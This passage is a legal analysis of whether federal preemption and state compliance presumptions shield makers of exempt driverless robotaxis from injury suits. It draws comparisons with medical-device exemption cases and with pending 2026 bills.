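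Whether the brake-pedal claim should succeed against a preemption defense depends on the reasons NHTSA gave for waiving the pedal requirement in FMVSS 135. If it found that passengers pressing a pedal would cause crashes, the company has a serious *Geier* defense. If it found only that the software brakes as well as a person using a pedal, the case looks like *Williamson*, and the claim should proceed. The Supreme Court has not applied either case to an exempt car, and a trial judge could reasonably rule either way. Under the current statute, the cyclist has a somewhat better case, because the company has to prove a federal purpose, and permission to omit the pedal is weak evidence of one by itself.

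Conditions attached to the exemption could change this for some claims. In *PLIVA v. Mensing* (2011), the Supreme Court held that federal law preempted failure-to-warn claims against generic drug manufacturers, because they could not change their labels on their own. If an Operational Authorization forbade Zoox to change its braking software without NHTSA's consent, Zoox could argue that it was in the same position. A speed limit in the authorization would not help Zoox, because its vehicles could always drive slower.

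### A steering wheel or better braking

Suppose a robotaxi hits a pedestrian at a crossing, and the pedestrian's lawyer is considering two complaints. One alleges that the car should have had a steering wheel so that the passenger could swerve. The other alleges that the software detected the pedestrian late and should have braked.

Zoox can argue that the steering-wheel complaint conflicts with the purpose of its exemption, even though NHTSA waived no rule on steering. A jury that accepted the complaint would in effect be deciding that nobody should sell cars without a driver, after NHTSA had decided that Zoox could run them. The claim is also weak on its facts, since a passenger reading a phone in the back of a robotaxi would probably not have taken the wheel in time.

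The braking complaint does not challenge the exemption. NHTSA said it had no authority to require better driving from Zoox, so it did not weigh the question and choose a level of driving performance that juries must accept. *Sprietsma* therefore applies, as does an older vehicle case, *Freightliner v. Myrick* (1995). There, the Court allowed claims that two trucks should have had antilock brakes, because a court had suspended the federal standard on the subject and a verdict could not conflict with a standard that was not in force.

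The company may reply that NHTSA reviewed the software and deliberately left driving performance open so that the technology could develop. Arizona's courts have heard a similar argument about automatic emergency braking, which NHTSA had promoted for years but not required. In 2019 an Arizona appeals court accepted that this policy preempted a claim over a car without the feature. In *Varela v. FCA US* (2022), the state's Supreme Court rejected that reasoning and let a mother sue after a Jeep without automatic braking ran into her car and killed her daughter. The court found that NHTSA had encouraged the technology but had not decided that manufacturers must be free to leave it out.

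If the plaintiff's expert proposes a car with manual controls as the alternative design for the risk-benefit test, the braking complaint becomes a complaint about the missing steering wheel. Zoox will then argue that the plaintiff is challenging what NHTSA allowed. The expert should instead propose an earlier braking threshold, a better-placed sensor or more testing at dusk, all of which Zoox could adopt without violating its exemption.

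| Claim against an exempt robotaxi | What NHTSA decided | Nearest case | Risk of preemption |
|---|---|---|---|
| No brake pedal | Waived the requirement | *Geier* or *Williamson*, depending on NHTSA's reasons | Substantial |
| No steering wheel | Waived no steering rule, but allowed a car without a driver | *Geier*, by analogy | Substantial |
| Badly placed camera | Allowed the car to run without mirrors; set no camera layout for driving | *Williamson* | Low to moderate |
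| Software braked too late | Set no standard | *Sprietsma* | Low |
| Company ran the car in rain that NHTSA's terms forbade | Prohibited it | None needed: the claim asks for what NHTSA required | Very low |

The table assumes a commercial exemption based on equal overall safety. Tesla has no exemption to rely on. If the Cybercab complies with the standards, subsection (e) applies as usual, and Tesla would have to show that the claim conflicts with the standards themselves, as in *Geier*.

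### How much the agency's opinion counts

NHTSA can tell a court whether it thinks federal law blocks a claim, either in the exemption notice or in a brief that government lawyers file in the lawsuit. In *Geier* the Court gave some weight to the department's view that airbag suits would interfere with its plan, and in *Williamson* it gave weight to the government's view that seat-belt suits would not.

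The Court was much less receptive in *Wyeth*. In 2006 the FDA had declared in the introduction to a new labeling rule that its approval of a label preempted state claims. The agency had given the public no chance to comment on that statement, which reversed a position it had held for years. The Court refused to defer to the statement, explaining that the weight of an agency's view depends on how thorough, consistent and persuasive it is.

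If NHTSA now declared that exemptions block injury suits, the declaration would be inconsistent with its earlier statements, and a court would want to know what had changed. Its 2017 guidance on automated driving, *A Vision for Safety*, listed regulating motor vehicle insurance and liability among the states' responsibilities. The 2025 Zoox letter also left other laws in place.

In *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), the Supreme Court abandoned the *Chevron* doctrine, under which courts since 1984 had accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear statute. Judges must now decide for themselves what a statute means, though they may still find an agency's reasoning persuasive. A judge would therefore not have to defer to NHTSA if it argued that "compliance" in section 30103(e) leaves out exempt cars.

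*Loper Bright* probably changes less about conflict preemption, because the Court had not been applying *Chevron* to that question. A judge will still take seriously the explanation NHTSA gave when it waived the brake-pedal rule, because NHTSA knows its own reasons best. But the judge will decide independently whether a lawsuit obstructs the waiver's purpose, because that is a legal question. The Court also warned in *Kansas v. Garcia* (2020) that federal law displaces state law, but the enforcement priorities or preferences of federal officials do not. NHTSA's explanation in the Federal Register will therefore usually count for more than a brief its lawyers write after the crash.

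### The SELF DRIVE Act of 2026

Congress could settle much of this by statute, and two bills in the 2025–2026 session try to settle part of it. The broader one is the *SELF DRIVE Act of 2026* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), which Representative Bob Latta introduced as H.R. 7390 on February 5, 2026. It would require every manufacturer of an automated driving system to develop a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is safe. The manufacturer would certify its own safety case and show it to NHTSA on request, but would not need prior approval.

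The wording of the safety case could matter in court. The bill as introduced required the manufacturer to support the conclusion that its system "will not present an unreasonable risk of accidents, death, or injury". The U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 7390* (2026), dated three days later, requires only the conclusion that the system "meets the need for motor vehicle safety". A plaintiff's lawyer would prefer the first version because unreasonable risk is close to the test a jury applies, and the company would have stated in writing before the crash that its system posed no such risk.

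Both versions would stop a state from keeping any law, requirement, standard "or other provision having the force and effect of law" that "prohibits in whole or in part" the manufacture or sale of a system that has a safety case. That language may reach lawsuits, because Congress used almost the same "force and effect of law" phrase when it deregulated airlines, and the Supreme Court held in *Northwest v. Ginsberg* (2014) that the phrase covered common-law claims. A company could argue that a verdict against all cars without pedals prohibits their sale in part. That would be much harder to argue about a verdict on late braking, because the company could fix the software and keep selling the car.

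The bill has its own savings clause, which copies the wording of existing law. Under it, compliance with the safety-case and crash-data provisions "does not exempt a person from liability at common law", so a company could not defend itself merely by producing its safety case. But the clause covers only those provisions, and another part of the bill would forbid NHTSA to require manual controls in a vehicle that only software can drive. Someone suing over a missing brake pedal would therefore face the same gap as under current law. The plaintiff would answer that this part of the bill limits federal standards, not state duties.

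About fourteen consumer and safety organizations, including the Center for Auto Safety and Public Citizen, objected to an earlier draft of the bill in January. In a joint letter, the National Association of Consumer Advocates' *Disregard for consumer safety, state and local law, and civil justice* (2026), they called the savings clause "extremely ambiguous" and warned that the bill threatened negligence and product liability claims. That description still fits the February texts for claims about manual controls, but it is too strong for claims about driving. The groups also objected that the draft defined the software as the driver, because nobody can sue software. The introduced bill does not contain that definition.

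The letter's other complaint was that the draft did not ban mandatory arbitration clauses, which send disputes to a private arbitrator instead of a court. These clauses matter most to robotaxi passengers, who accept the company's terms when they book. Even a passenger with a strong claim that survives preemption might not get a jury. The cyclist never agreed to any terms and could still go to court.

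The bill would also open the test-vehicle exemption in section 30112(b)(10) to any manufacturer of an automated driving system and let the Secretary authorize limited paid service under it. Sidley's *Members of Congress Propose a New Bill to Regulate Autonomous Vehicles*, a law firm's analysis of the January draft, calls this a potentially significant new route for noncompliant vehicles. The exemption would be a poor basis for a preemption defense because the Secretary would not have to find that the vehicle was as safe as a compliant one, and the limits on service would exist to keep testing from becoming full deployment.

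### The BUILD America 250 Act

The other bill, H.R. 8870, is a five-year transportation funding package. Its section on automated commercial vehicles covers trucks of at least 10,001 pounds, large passenger vehicles and vehicles carrying hazardous materials, so it would not apply to the cyclist's robotaxi. Manufacturers of the covered vehicles would have to write a safety case showing that the vehicle is at least as safe as one with a human driver.

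Its liability provision is more useful to injured people than anything in the SELF DRIVE Act. When a vehicle drives itself at Level 4 or 5, where no human has to take over, the manufacturer must normally "assume and observe duties otherwise applicable to a human driver" that concern operating the vehicle in real time. Sidley's *The BUILD America 250 Act* concludes that the manufacturer will be treated as the driver for liability purposes. A plaintiff hit by a driverless truck that ran a red light could then rely on the ordinary rules for drivers, without having to find the engineering mistake that caused the crash. The bill keeps strict liability and existing common-law defenses, so a manufacturer could still argue that the injured person was partly at fault.

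The bill would not expressly preempt injury suits. The Secretary of Transportation can already declare that a state truck-safety rule is incompatible with federal rules, has no safety benefit or unreasonably burdens commerce, and the bill would extend that power to automated trucks. Truck regulators have seldom used it. They did so in 2018 against California's rules on drivers' meal and rest breaks, and a federal appeals court upheld their decision by relying on *Chevron*, which courts can no longer do.

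Some committee members wanted the bill to limit lawsuits. The committee voted 36 to 28 for an amendment under which a company that rents or leases out trucks would have no duty to add equipment that federal standards did not require when the truck was built or first sold (AMPO, 2026). If NHTSA had exempted the truck from a standard, the leasing company would argue that the missing equipment was never required. The committee voted 34 to 30 against a proposal to bar punitive damages (extra money awarded to punish a defendant) against trailer manufacturers that meet federal rear-guard standards.

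A more sweeping proposal, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment Offered by Mr. Mast of Florida* (2026), would have changed "does not exempt" to "exempts" in the savings clause, section 30103(e), so that a manufacturer that complied with a standard could not be liable for failing to exceed it. In August, Representative Mike Flood and Senator Deb Fischer introduced bills with the same aim. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Uniform Vehicle Safety Standards Act of 2026* (2026) would, according to its official title, prohibit common-law liability for failing to build or equip a vehicle beyond "applicable motor vehicle safety standards".

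The two proposals would treat an exempt car differently. The Mast wording would protect only a manufacturer that complies, and Zoox does not comply with the waived part of FMVSS 135. Under the August title, a company could argue that a waived standard is not an applicable one, so a brake pedal would go beyond what the standards require and the cyclist's claim would fail. Either version could also start a dispute about software, in which companies would argue that better driving exceeds the standards and plaintiffs would answer that there is no driving standard to exceed.

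*ATA Backs Bill to Preserve Universal Vehicle Safety Regs* (American Trucking Associations, 2026) supports the August bill, arguing that manufacturers should be able to rely on NHTSA's expert judgment instead of learning years later from a jury that meeting every standard was not enough. This argument is reasonable where NHTSA has studied a feature and chosen a level of performance, but it has little force for automated driving, where NHTSA has not yet set a level.

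As of early December 2026, none of these bills is law. A House subcommittee approved the SELF DRIVE Act by 12 votes to 11 on February 10, the last action listed in FastDemocracy's *SELF DRIVE Act of 2026* (2026). In June, the parties on its committee still had not reached agreement, according to Peters, Fischer and Little's *House Passes Autonomous Vehicles Framework for Commercial Motor Vehicles* (2026). Despite that title, the transportation committee, not the full House, had approved the BUILD America 250 Act, by 62 votes to 2 on May 22. In November, Davis criticized the committee's likely Democratic leader in *Bury the BUILD Act and start over in 2027* (2026) for wanting to use the bill as the starting point for new legislation in 2027.

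Unenacted bills lapse when this Congress ends in early January, and their sponsors would have to introduce them again. Even if the next Congress passed one, courts generally do not apply a new liability rule to an earlier injury unless Congress clearly tells them to. The current version of section 30103 would therefore most likely still govern the cyclist's claim.

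## Court rulings on medical devices sold under exemptions

A judge hearing the cyclist's case will find little case law on exempt cars, but more than thirty years of rulings on medical devices sold under exemptions. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates these devices under the Medical Device Amendments of 1976. Congress passed that law after the Dalkon Shield, a contraceptive device, caused infections and deaths, and after some states had begun to regulate devices themselves.

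An express preemption clause, section 360k(a) of title 21, bars states from keeping any "requirement" that relates to a device's safety or effectiveness and is "different from, or in addition to" a federal requirement. A court therefore has to decide what the FDA required of the device and whether the patient's claim would require something else.

### Four ways to reach patients

Premarket approval is the FDA's strictest route, used for high-risk devices such as replacement heart valves. The maker submits its safety studies, a full description of the device and its manufacture, and the proposed label. The FDA must find a reasonable assurance that the device is safe and effective. After approval, the maker needs the agency's permission for any change that would affect safety. The FDA spent an average of 1,200 hours on each application, according to 1987 congressional testimony that the U.S.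 Supreme Court relied on in *Medtronic, Inc. v. Lohr* (1996).

Under 510(k) clearance, a maker has to show only that its device is "substantially equivalent" to one already on the market. The older device could be one sold before 1976 that the FDA had never reviewed. The FDA spent about 20 hours on each clearance. The Eleventh Circuit, a federal appeals court, put the cost of clearance at $50 to $2,000 per device, compared with $111,000 to $828,000 for premarket approval. In 2005 the FDA cleared 3,148 devices this way and gave premarket approval to 32.

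An investigational device exemption lets a maker test an unapproved device on patients. The maker submits earlier results, a study plan, a risk analysis, a description of how it will make the device, and the patient consent form. The FDA can refuse if the risks outweigh the expected benefits to patients and the value of the knowledge gained, or if the study is unsound. A device in an approved study is exempt from performance standards and most of the FDA's general manufacturing rules.

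The humanitarian device exemption is for devices that treat rare conditions. Sullivan (2016), on a blog for lawyers who defend device makers, gives the limit as fewer than 4,000 patients a year, which Congress raised to 8,000 later in 2016. The maker does not have to prove that the device works, but the probable benefit must outweigh the risk. The FDA allowed a heart pump for children with failing hearts under this exemption, although fewer than half of the children who used it survived.

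### A pacemaker and a catheter in the Supreme Court

Lora Lohr depended on a Medtronic pacemaker. It failed in 1990, and she needed emergency surgery. The probable cause was a defect in the lead, the wire that carries the signal to the heart, which the FDA had cleared through 510(k) in 1982. Lohr sued, and Medtronic argued that section 360k barred her whole lawsuit.

In *Medtronic v. Lohr* (1996), all nine justices let Lora Lohr's design claim over her pacemaker lead proceed. The 510(k) process was "focused on equivalence, not safety", and the FDA had not required the lead to take any particular form. The agency had also warned Medtronic that calling the clearance an official approval would be misleading. The Court treated 510(k) as an exemption from full review, which Congress created so that new devices could compete with older ones on the same terms. Because patients could already sue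 the makers of the older devices, they could also sue Medtronic.

The Supreme Court voted five to four to let Lohr's claims about manufacturing and warnings proceed. The FDA regulated both, for example by requiring manufacturers to run a quality-assurance program and list hazards on the label, but these rules applied to nearly every device. The majority held that such general rules did not displace a manufacturer's ordinary duty of care.

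In *Riegel v. Medtronic, Inc.* (2008), the Supreme Court held, eight to one, that federal law barred claims that the design and label of a catheter with premarket approval were unsafe. Charles Riegel's doctor had inflated the catheter in a badly calcified artery, which the label advised against, and to ten atmospheres, above the label's limit of eight. It burst, and Riegel needed emergency bypass surgery. The FDA had reviewed this particular catheter, found reasonable assurance that it was safe, and required Medtronic to make it almost exactly as approved. A verdict that it should have been safer would have added a requirement to the FDA's. Justice Scalia, writing for the Court, described premarket approval as "in no sense an exemption from federal safety review".

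Justice Scalia also argued that juries are poor judges of such designs because they see the injured patient and not the patients whom the device helped. Justice Ginsburg replied in dissent that the FDA reviews new drugs at least as rigorously, and patients had been suing drug companies for decades. No preemption clause covers prescription drugs, and the drug lawsuit in *Wyeth* went ahead a year later. Medtronic therefore needed the preemption clause for devices, as well as careful federal review, to defeat Riegel's claims.

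### Experimental devices

An investigational exemption falls between the two. The FDA examines the particular device, as it does for premarket approval, but has not found it safe and effective. The federal appeals courts at first sided with the makers, though their rulings bind only the trial courts in their own regions.

Albert Slater had a cataract removed in 1984 and received an experimental artificial lens called the Stableflex. His eye became painful and infected, and a surgeon had to remove the lens. Slater claimed that the design was defective and argued that a verdict would not conflict with the FDA's rules, because they contained no design requirements for such lenses. The Seventh Circuit rejected that argument in *Slater v. Optical Radiation Corporation* (1992). Judge Posner reasoned that the FDA cannot specify a safe design for a device when the purpose of the study is to find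 out whether it is safe, so its requirements at that stage concern how the maker runs the study. By allowing the study, the agency had also decided that the lens was safe enough to try on people, and Slater's claim contradicted that decision.

The court left several claims open, including those for negligent surgery, a contaminated lens and failure to obtain informed consent. Slater had signed a form that described the risks and told him he had a choice of treatments. Judge Posner relied on that choice when he answered the objection that the ruling left patients without a remedy.

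Margaret Becker received the same lens in the same year, but she said nobody told her that it was experimental. Her consent forms did not mention a study, and she learned which lens she had from an article in 1991. She argued that the exemption did not cover her lens without her informed consent, so the maker had no federal protection. In *Becker v. Optical Radiation Corporation* (1995), the Second Circuit ruled against her whether or not the exemption applied. If the exemption applied, the reasoning in *Slater* barred her claims, and if it did not, the lens needed premarket approval and a verdict would add to the requirements of that process. She had not sued for lack of consent, so the court did not decide that claim.

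The second half of that reasoning is hard to defend after *Riegel*, in which the Supreme Court based preemption on the specific requirements that premarket approval creates. The FDA had never given the Stableflex that approval. On Becker's facts, a maker that lost its exemption would have received the legal protection of an approval it never obtained.

After *Lohr*, the Supreme Court sent Ada Martin's case back to the Sixth Circuit for reconsideration. Martin had received one of fifty experimental devices that combined a pacemaker and a defibrillator, and she alleged that it malfunctioned. In *Martin v. Telectronics Pacing Systems, Inc.* (1997), the Sixth Circuit again ruled for the maker on every claim. It distinguished *Lohr* because the FDA had weighed the risks and benefits of this particular device, and an Ohio jury might weigh them differently. It barred even the manufacturing claim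 because the FDA had exempted the device from its general manufacturing rules.

The Martins lost two better arguments because of their own pleadings. The court accepted that a claim for violating the FDA's rules on the device would survive, but they had not made one in the trial court. They also argued that the faulty part was probably an adapter that the FDA had cleared separately through 510(k). Under *Lohr*, that clearance could have saved a claim about the adapter, but they had already agreed to treat the device as a single experimental system.

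Other courts have ruled more favorably for patients. The Missouri Supreme Court allowed negligence, strict liability and warning claims over an experimental lens in *Connelly v. Iolab* (1996). In *Lewis v. Intermedics Intraocular*, another lens case decided after *Lohr*, the Fifth Circuit set aside a judgment that the maker had won on preemption. The Supreme Court has not settled the disagreement.

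Trial courts have sided with makers of devices sold under a humanitarian device exemption (HDE). In *Brandt v. Medtronic* (2016), a federal judge in Nevada dismissed claims over a device for a rare stomach disorder because the device had gone through a premarket approval process, "albeit through an HDE". A Massachusetts judge ruled similarly in *Sundaramurthy v. Abbott Vascular* (2022), according to Bexis, another writer on the defense lawyers' blog. These rulings are easier to defend than *Martin*, since the FDA has decided that a humanitarian device can be used to treat patients outside a study.

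| FDA route | What the FDA decides | Claims that the design was unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Premarket approval | Reasonable assurance of safety and effectiveness | Preempted (*Riegel*) |
| 510(k) clearance | Equivalent to a device already on sale | Survive (*Lohr*) |
| Investigational exemption | Risks acceptable for a study | Usually preempted; courts disagree |
| Humanitarian exemption | Probable benefit outweighs risk | Preempted in the trial-court rulings above |

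### Claims that the maker broke the FDA's terms

William Chambers had an experimental hip implant that broke when he slipped and fell in 1992. Replacing it cost $43,000 and left him with chronic pain and in need of a cane. To get an exemption for the implant, its maker, Osteonics, had told the FDA that the metal would meet a specified hardness. It had also promised to x-ray every implant, discard any with flaws and keep the x-rays permanently. Chambers's experts found that the metal was too soft and contained flaws. Osteonics had thrown out the x-ray of his implant after about six months.

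In *Chambers v. Osteonics Corporation* (1997), the Seventh Circuit barred the claims for strict liability and breach of warranty because they could make Osteonics liable even if its implant met every FDA term. It let the negligent manufacturing claim go to trial because that claim required only that the company do what it had promised the agency. The court saw no reason to protect a manufacturer that ignored the FDA's terms, and it noted that a study of badly made implants would reveal little about the design.

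In *Chambers*, the court found modest evidence enough for a jury. Osteonics had a checklist on which its workers had initialled every manufacturing step, and Chambers could not say which step went wrong. The court relied on the experts' tests of the broken implant together with the missing x-ray.

In what lawyers call a parallel claim, the plaintiff alleges that the maker broke a federal requirement and that the same conduct breached a duty under state tort law. The term comes from *Lohr*, where the Court held that a state may award damages when its duties "parallel" federal ones. *Riegel* confirmed the rule for devices with premarket approval, although the plaintiff in that case had raised the argument too late.

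Parallel claims are difficult to bring. The plaintiff must identify a sufficiently specific federal requirement that the manufacturer broke, and the Congressional Research Service (2012) reported that courts disagreed on whether manufacturing-defect claims qualify. The plaintiff must also rely on a duty that state law already recognises. In *Buckman v. Plaintiffs' Legal Committee* (2001), the Supreme Court held that patients could not sue over false statements made to the FDA to get bone screws cleared, because punishing fraud on the FDA is the FDA's job.

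Some claims survive preemption. Faegre Drinker, a law firm that defends manufacturers, describes one in *Blurry Vision in Two Courts Leads to Denial of Preemption* (2022). In *Glover v. Bausch & Lomb*, a cataract patient with damaged vision alleged that the maker had not reported earlier injuries to the FDA, and the Second Circuit refused to treat her claim as preempted. But in November 2025 a magistrate judge in New York recommended dismissing most of the claims in a case over a cochlear implant, as the same firm reported in *NY Federal Court Ruling Strengthens FDA Preemption for Class III Device Manufacturers* (2025). *Loper Bright*, which ended judicial deference to agencies, has not weakened *Riegel*. One trial court has rejected the argument that it did, according to Winston & Strawn's *District Court Recognizes Loper Bright Does Not Undermine Basis for Express Preemption*, and the *Riegel*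 majority had found the statute clear without relying on the FDA's interpretation.

### Applying the device cases to an exempt car

Zoox's lawyers will want to cite *Martin*, in which a federal agency's decision to allow an experimental product after examining it barred the injured person's design claim. But the vehicle statute has no clause like section 360k that reaches jury verdicts, and its savings clause is broader than anything in the device law. Zoox therefore has to prove a conflict with a federal purpose, whereas a device maker wins by showing that a verdict would add to what the FDA required.

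In *Slater*, Judge Posner described the design claim as a "direct collision with federal policy" because the FDA had decided that the lens could go to patients. Zoox could say the same about a claim that its car should have had a brake pedal. The cyclist's best answer is that Slater consented, choosing an experimental lens over ordinary treatment after reading about the risks. A robotaxi passenger who has been told about the exemption has made a somewhat similar choice, but a cyclist hit by the car has not.

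The device cases are more useful for interpreting a safety finding. The finding that Zoox's car is as safe overall as a compliant one resembles a 510(k) finding, and a plaintiff will quote *Lohr* on equivalence. For equipment, though, the Zoox finding is stronger evidence of safety than a 510(k) finding, because the compliant car meets standards that NHTSA wrote for safety, while the pacemaker lead in *Lohr* was compared with devices that the FDA had not reviewed. For driving software, which no federal standard covers, the Zoox finding closely resembles the one in *Lohr*.

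Even on equipment, Zoox's situation differs from *Riegel* in an important way, because Medtronic had to build the catheter as the FDA approved it, while Zoox remains free to install a pedal.

*Chambers* applies best here because it does not depend on any weakness in the exemption. It supports a claim that the car was driving in rain that NHTSA's terms did not allow it to drive in. The lawyer should also get Zoox's application, since the promises Osteonics broke were in the information it gave the FDA to get its exemption. A promise in the application will help most if NHTSA made it a condition of the exemption. The lawyer should be careful about accusing Zoox of misleading NHTSA, because a claim based only on that would face a preemption defense under *Buckman*.

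In *Chambers v. Osteonics*, the missing x-ray helped the plaintiff because Osteonics had promised to keep it. Zoox's 2025 demonstration letter requires Zoox to keep video for four months. The cyclist therefore could not rely on *Chambers* if Zoox deleted a video after five months and had no other reason to keep it, but might be able to if Zoox deleted it after two months.

The SELF DRIVE Act could narrow the gap between the two statutes. It would displace certain state laws and "requirements", and the Court held in *Riegel* that Congress's use of that word ordinarily covers common-law duties. The bill's savings clause might persuade a court to read the word more narrowly. Without a clear savings clause, a company with an exempt car could rely directly on the device cases.

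## How an exemption counts as evidence of fault or defect

If the cyclist's claim survives the preemption motion, a jury decides whether the car was defective or the company was careless. Both sides will want to use the exemption as evidence. The judge decides how much of that evidence the jury hears, and state law determines what the jury may conclude from it.

### The ordinary rules

Many courts start from the Restatements, summaries of the common law by the American Law Institute, a private body of judges, lawyers and professors. The institute approved its volume on product liability in May 1997. *Restatement Third, Torts* (Henderson, Patterson and colleagues, 1997) reprints the rules with commentary.

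Under Section 4 of that volume, a design that violates an applicable safety regulation is defective with respect to the risks the regulators wanted to reduce. If the design complies, the jury may count that in its favor but can still find a defect.

The institute's volume on physical and emotional harm has corresponding rules for negligence. Under Section 14, an unexcused violation is negligence per se. Under Section 16, compliance is evidence of care, and a defendant is not negligent for omitting a precaution that the law forbids.

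Under Section 15, a violation is not negligence if it was reasonable in light of the person's childhood or disability, if the person took reasonable care to comply, or if the person had no reason to know the facts that made the law apply. A violation is also excused if the law's requirements were presented to the public in a confusing way, or if obeying the law would have been more dangerous than breaking it. New York's highest court applied the last idea in *Tedla v. Ellman* (1939). A car had hit a woman and her brother as they walked along a highway with their backs to the traffic, although a statute required pedestrians to face it. The court held that they were not automatically negligent, because the traffic on the other side was much heavier.

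Section 4's drafters accepted that a judge might occasionally treat compliance as conclusive when the standard is recent, addresses the exact design issue in dispute, and came out of a thorough and expert process. They added that compliance deserves little or no weight if the company misled the agency. Geistfeld (2023) similarly distinguishes regulations that set a minimum level of safety from those that fully resolve the safety question.

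### An exempt car under those rules

A Zoox car without a brake pedal neither violates nor complies with the pedal rule, so the company needs no excuse under section 15, and neither part of section 4 applies to the missing pedal. The jury instead applies the general tests for defective design and reasonable care, and considers the exemption as one piece of evidence.

A company might ask the judge to treat the exemption as conclusive, as the drafters allowed for some standards. The Zoox grant meets their criteria fairly well on the pedal, since it dates from July 2026, deals with the specific equipment, and was made by NHTSA after public comment. But under section 30103(e), even full compliance with FMVSS 135 would not free the company from common-law liability, so a court is more likely to let the jury weigh the exemption.

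The ordinary rules still apply to any requirement that NHTSA did not waive. If a Zoox car failed a part of FMVSS 135 that is still in force, such as a stopping-distance test, its design would be defective in that respect under section 4.

NHTSA also grants a narrower exemption that does not excuse the violation itself. Under sections 30118 and 30120 of the U.S. Code, it can excuse a manufacturer from a recall if it finds that a failure to meet a standard is inconsequential to safety. In a 2025 decision about tires that did not meet FMVSS 139, the agency stressed that it was excusing the company only from notifying owners and providing a free remedy. An injured driver could still plead the violation, although the finding would help the company argue that the flaw did not cause the crash.

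A company without an exemption has to rely on the excuses in section 15. Suppose a Zoox car hit someone in 2024, when the company was relying on its own certification. If a court decided that the car violated FMVSS 135, Zoox would argue that it had read the standard reasonably and taken care to comply. Tesla could argue that a pedal in a Cybercab would cause more crashes than it prevented. That excuse is weaker because Congress gave manufacturers a procedure for making that case to NHTSA, and Tesla did not use it.

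### State statutes that presume a product is safe

Texas gives compliance much more weight than the Restatement does. Section 82.008 of its Civil Practice and Remedies Code (text at FindLaw) creates a presumption that a manufacturer is not liable for a design that met mandatory federal safety standards. Those standards must have applied when the company made the product and "governed the product risk that allegedly caused harm". The injured person can rebut the presumption by proving that the standards were inadequate to protect the public, or that the manufacturer withheld or misrepresented relevant information.

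The Supreme Court of Texas showed how hard the presumption is to rebut in *American Honda Motor Co., Inc. v. Sarah Milburn* (2024). Milburn was riding in the third-row middle seat of an Uber, a 2011 Honda Odyssey, when a pickup truck hit it. The seat belt hung from the ceiling and had a detachable lower anchor, which nobody had latched. She had buckled the belt across her chest but not her lap, and the crash left her quadriplegic. In tests for her lawyers, 50 of 53 people fastened an unanchored belt wrongly. The jury found the federal standard inadequate, valued her injuries at about $37 million and assigned Honda 63 percent of the responsibility.

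The court reversed, and Milburn recovered nothing from Honda. It held that a plaintiff must prove the standard inadequate separately from proving the product defective, because otherwise the presumption would have no effect. NHTSA had expressly allowed detachable belts in such seats after weighing the risk that people would misuse them, and neither of Milburn's experts had analysed that decision. A plaintiff might succeed with evidence that the agency ignored a risk, considered only cost or weighed the factors wrongly, or that later data had made the standard outdated. Justice Devine of the Supreme Court of Texas dissented, objecting that these requirements made a rebuttable presumption conclusive.

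In *Milburn*, the Texas court also treated whether a car met the federal standards that governed the risk as a question of law, which the judge decides in most cases. In an earlier suit over a 2002 Lexus, reported at Justia (2011), the jury had to decide this.

This presumption does not help an exempt company defend its driving software. In *Kia Motors v. Ruiz* (2014), the same court refused to apply it to a claim that faulty wiring had kept an airbag from deploying, because the federal standard tested how well airbags protected people when they deployed and did not cover the risk that they would fail to deploy. Similarly, no federal standard covers the risk that software will misjudge a cyclist.

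Zoox might argue that its car met every standard "applicable to the product" because NHTSA had waived the brake pedal rule. But the standard must also have governed the risk, and the waiver left the car with no pedal requirement to meet. Zoox would then compare itself with Honda, whose belt NHTSA had also expressly allowed. NHTSA wrote the belt option into the standard for every manufacturer, however, while an exemption is a decision about one company. *Milburn* left open whether the presumption covers a design that a regulation neither authorizes nor forbids.

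Tesla runs its Cybercabs in Austin, so the Texas statute may matter to it first. If Tesla argues that the pedal rule does not apply to a car without a driver, it will struggle to argue that the rule governed the risk of having no pedal.

Zoox has a better argument under a second presumption in the Texas statute, which covers products subject to federal approval or licensing before sale. This presumption requires that the manufacturer complied with all the agency's procedures and requirements, and that the agency approved the product for sale "after full consideration of the product's risks and benefits". The July 2026 grant, made after a finding on overall safety, lets Zoox manufacture and commercially deploy a car that it otherwise could not. The cyclist would answer that NHTSA lifted a prohibition but never approved the car itself, and that the agency said it had no authority to demand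 better driving. The 2025 demonstration letter would not qualify, because it did not approve anything for sale.

A plaintiff can rebut this second presumption by proving that the company withheld material information from the agency and that the information was causally related to the injury. Zoox would probably invoke *Buckman*, which bars suits over fraud on the FDA. The Fifth Circuit accepted a similar argument under the neighboring Texas section on drug warnings in *Lofton v. McNeil* (2012), where the FDA itself had not found fraud.

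*Government rules defense* (Florida Senate, 2025), section 768.1256 of the Florida Statutes, creates a presumption that a product is not defective if it complied with the relevant safety rules, and a presumption that it is defective if it did not. Both presumptions apply only if the rules were designed to prevent the type of harm that occurred and compliance was a condition of selling the product. Neither presumption probably applies to the missing pedal in an exempt car, because the car did not comply with the pedal rule but the exemption meant that compliance was no longer a condition of sale. If NHTSA decides that the Cybercab violates FMVSS 135, Tesla could face the presumption of defect in Florida on a claim that the missing pedal caused a crash.

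*Milburn* lists nine more states with a presumption favoring compliant products: Colorado, Indiana, Kansas, Kentucky, Michigan, North Dakota, Oklahoma, Tennessee and Utah. California and Nevada, where Zoox ran its demonstration vehicles, are not on the list. Michigan's version is the most useful to an exempt company because it also covers an aspect of a product that a responsible federal agency "approved". Kansas treats a noncomplying product as defective unless the seller proves that not complying was reasonably prudent. A cyclist there could argue that an exempt car literally does not comply, and the company would offer the exemption as proof that not complying was reasonably prudent.

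| Statute | Claim that an exempt car needed a brake pedal | Claim that its software failed to yield |
|---|---|---|
| Texas, compliance with standards | Probably no presumption | No presumption |
| Texas, approval before sale | Company has an arguable presumption | Company's argument is weak |
| Florida | Probably no presumption for either side | No presumption for either side |
| Michigan | Company has an arguable presumption | Company's argument is weak |
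| Kansas | Cyclist may argue that the car is presumed defective; the exemption is strong rebuttal | No presumption for either side |

These presumptions concern the product, so they largely don't cover a claim that the company operated a car without defects carelessly, for example by sending it out in a storm. The Texas section also excludes manufacturing defects, so it gives no protection against a claim over a badly assembled sensor.

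### The company's evidence

In federal court, the hearsay rule has an exception for official findings from a legally authorized investigation, unless there is reason to distrust them. The Supreme Court held in *Beech Aircraft v. Rainey* (1988) that the exception can cover an investigator's conclusions as well as the facts. The company can probably use the exception to introduce the Federal Register notice and the equal-safety finding.

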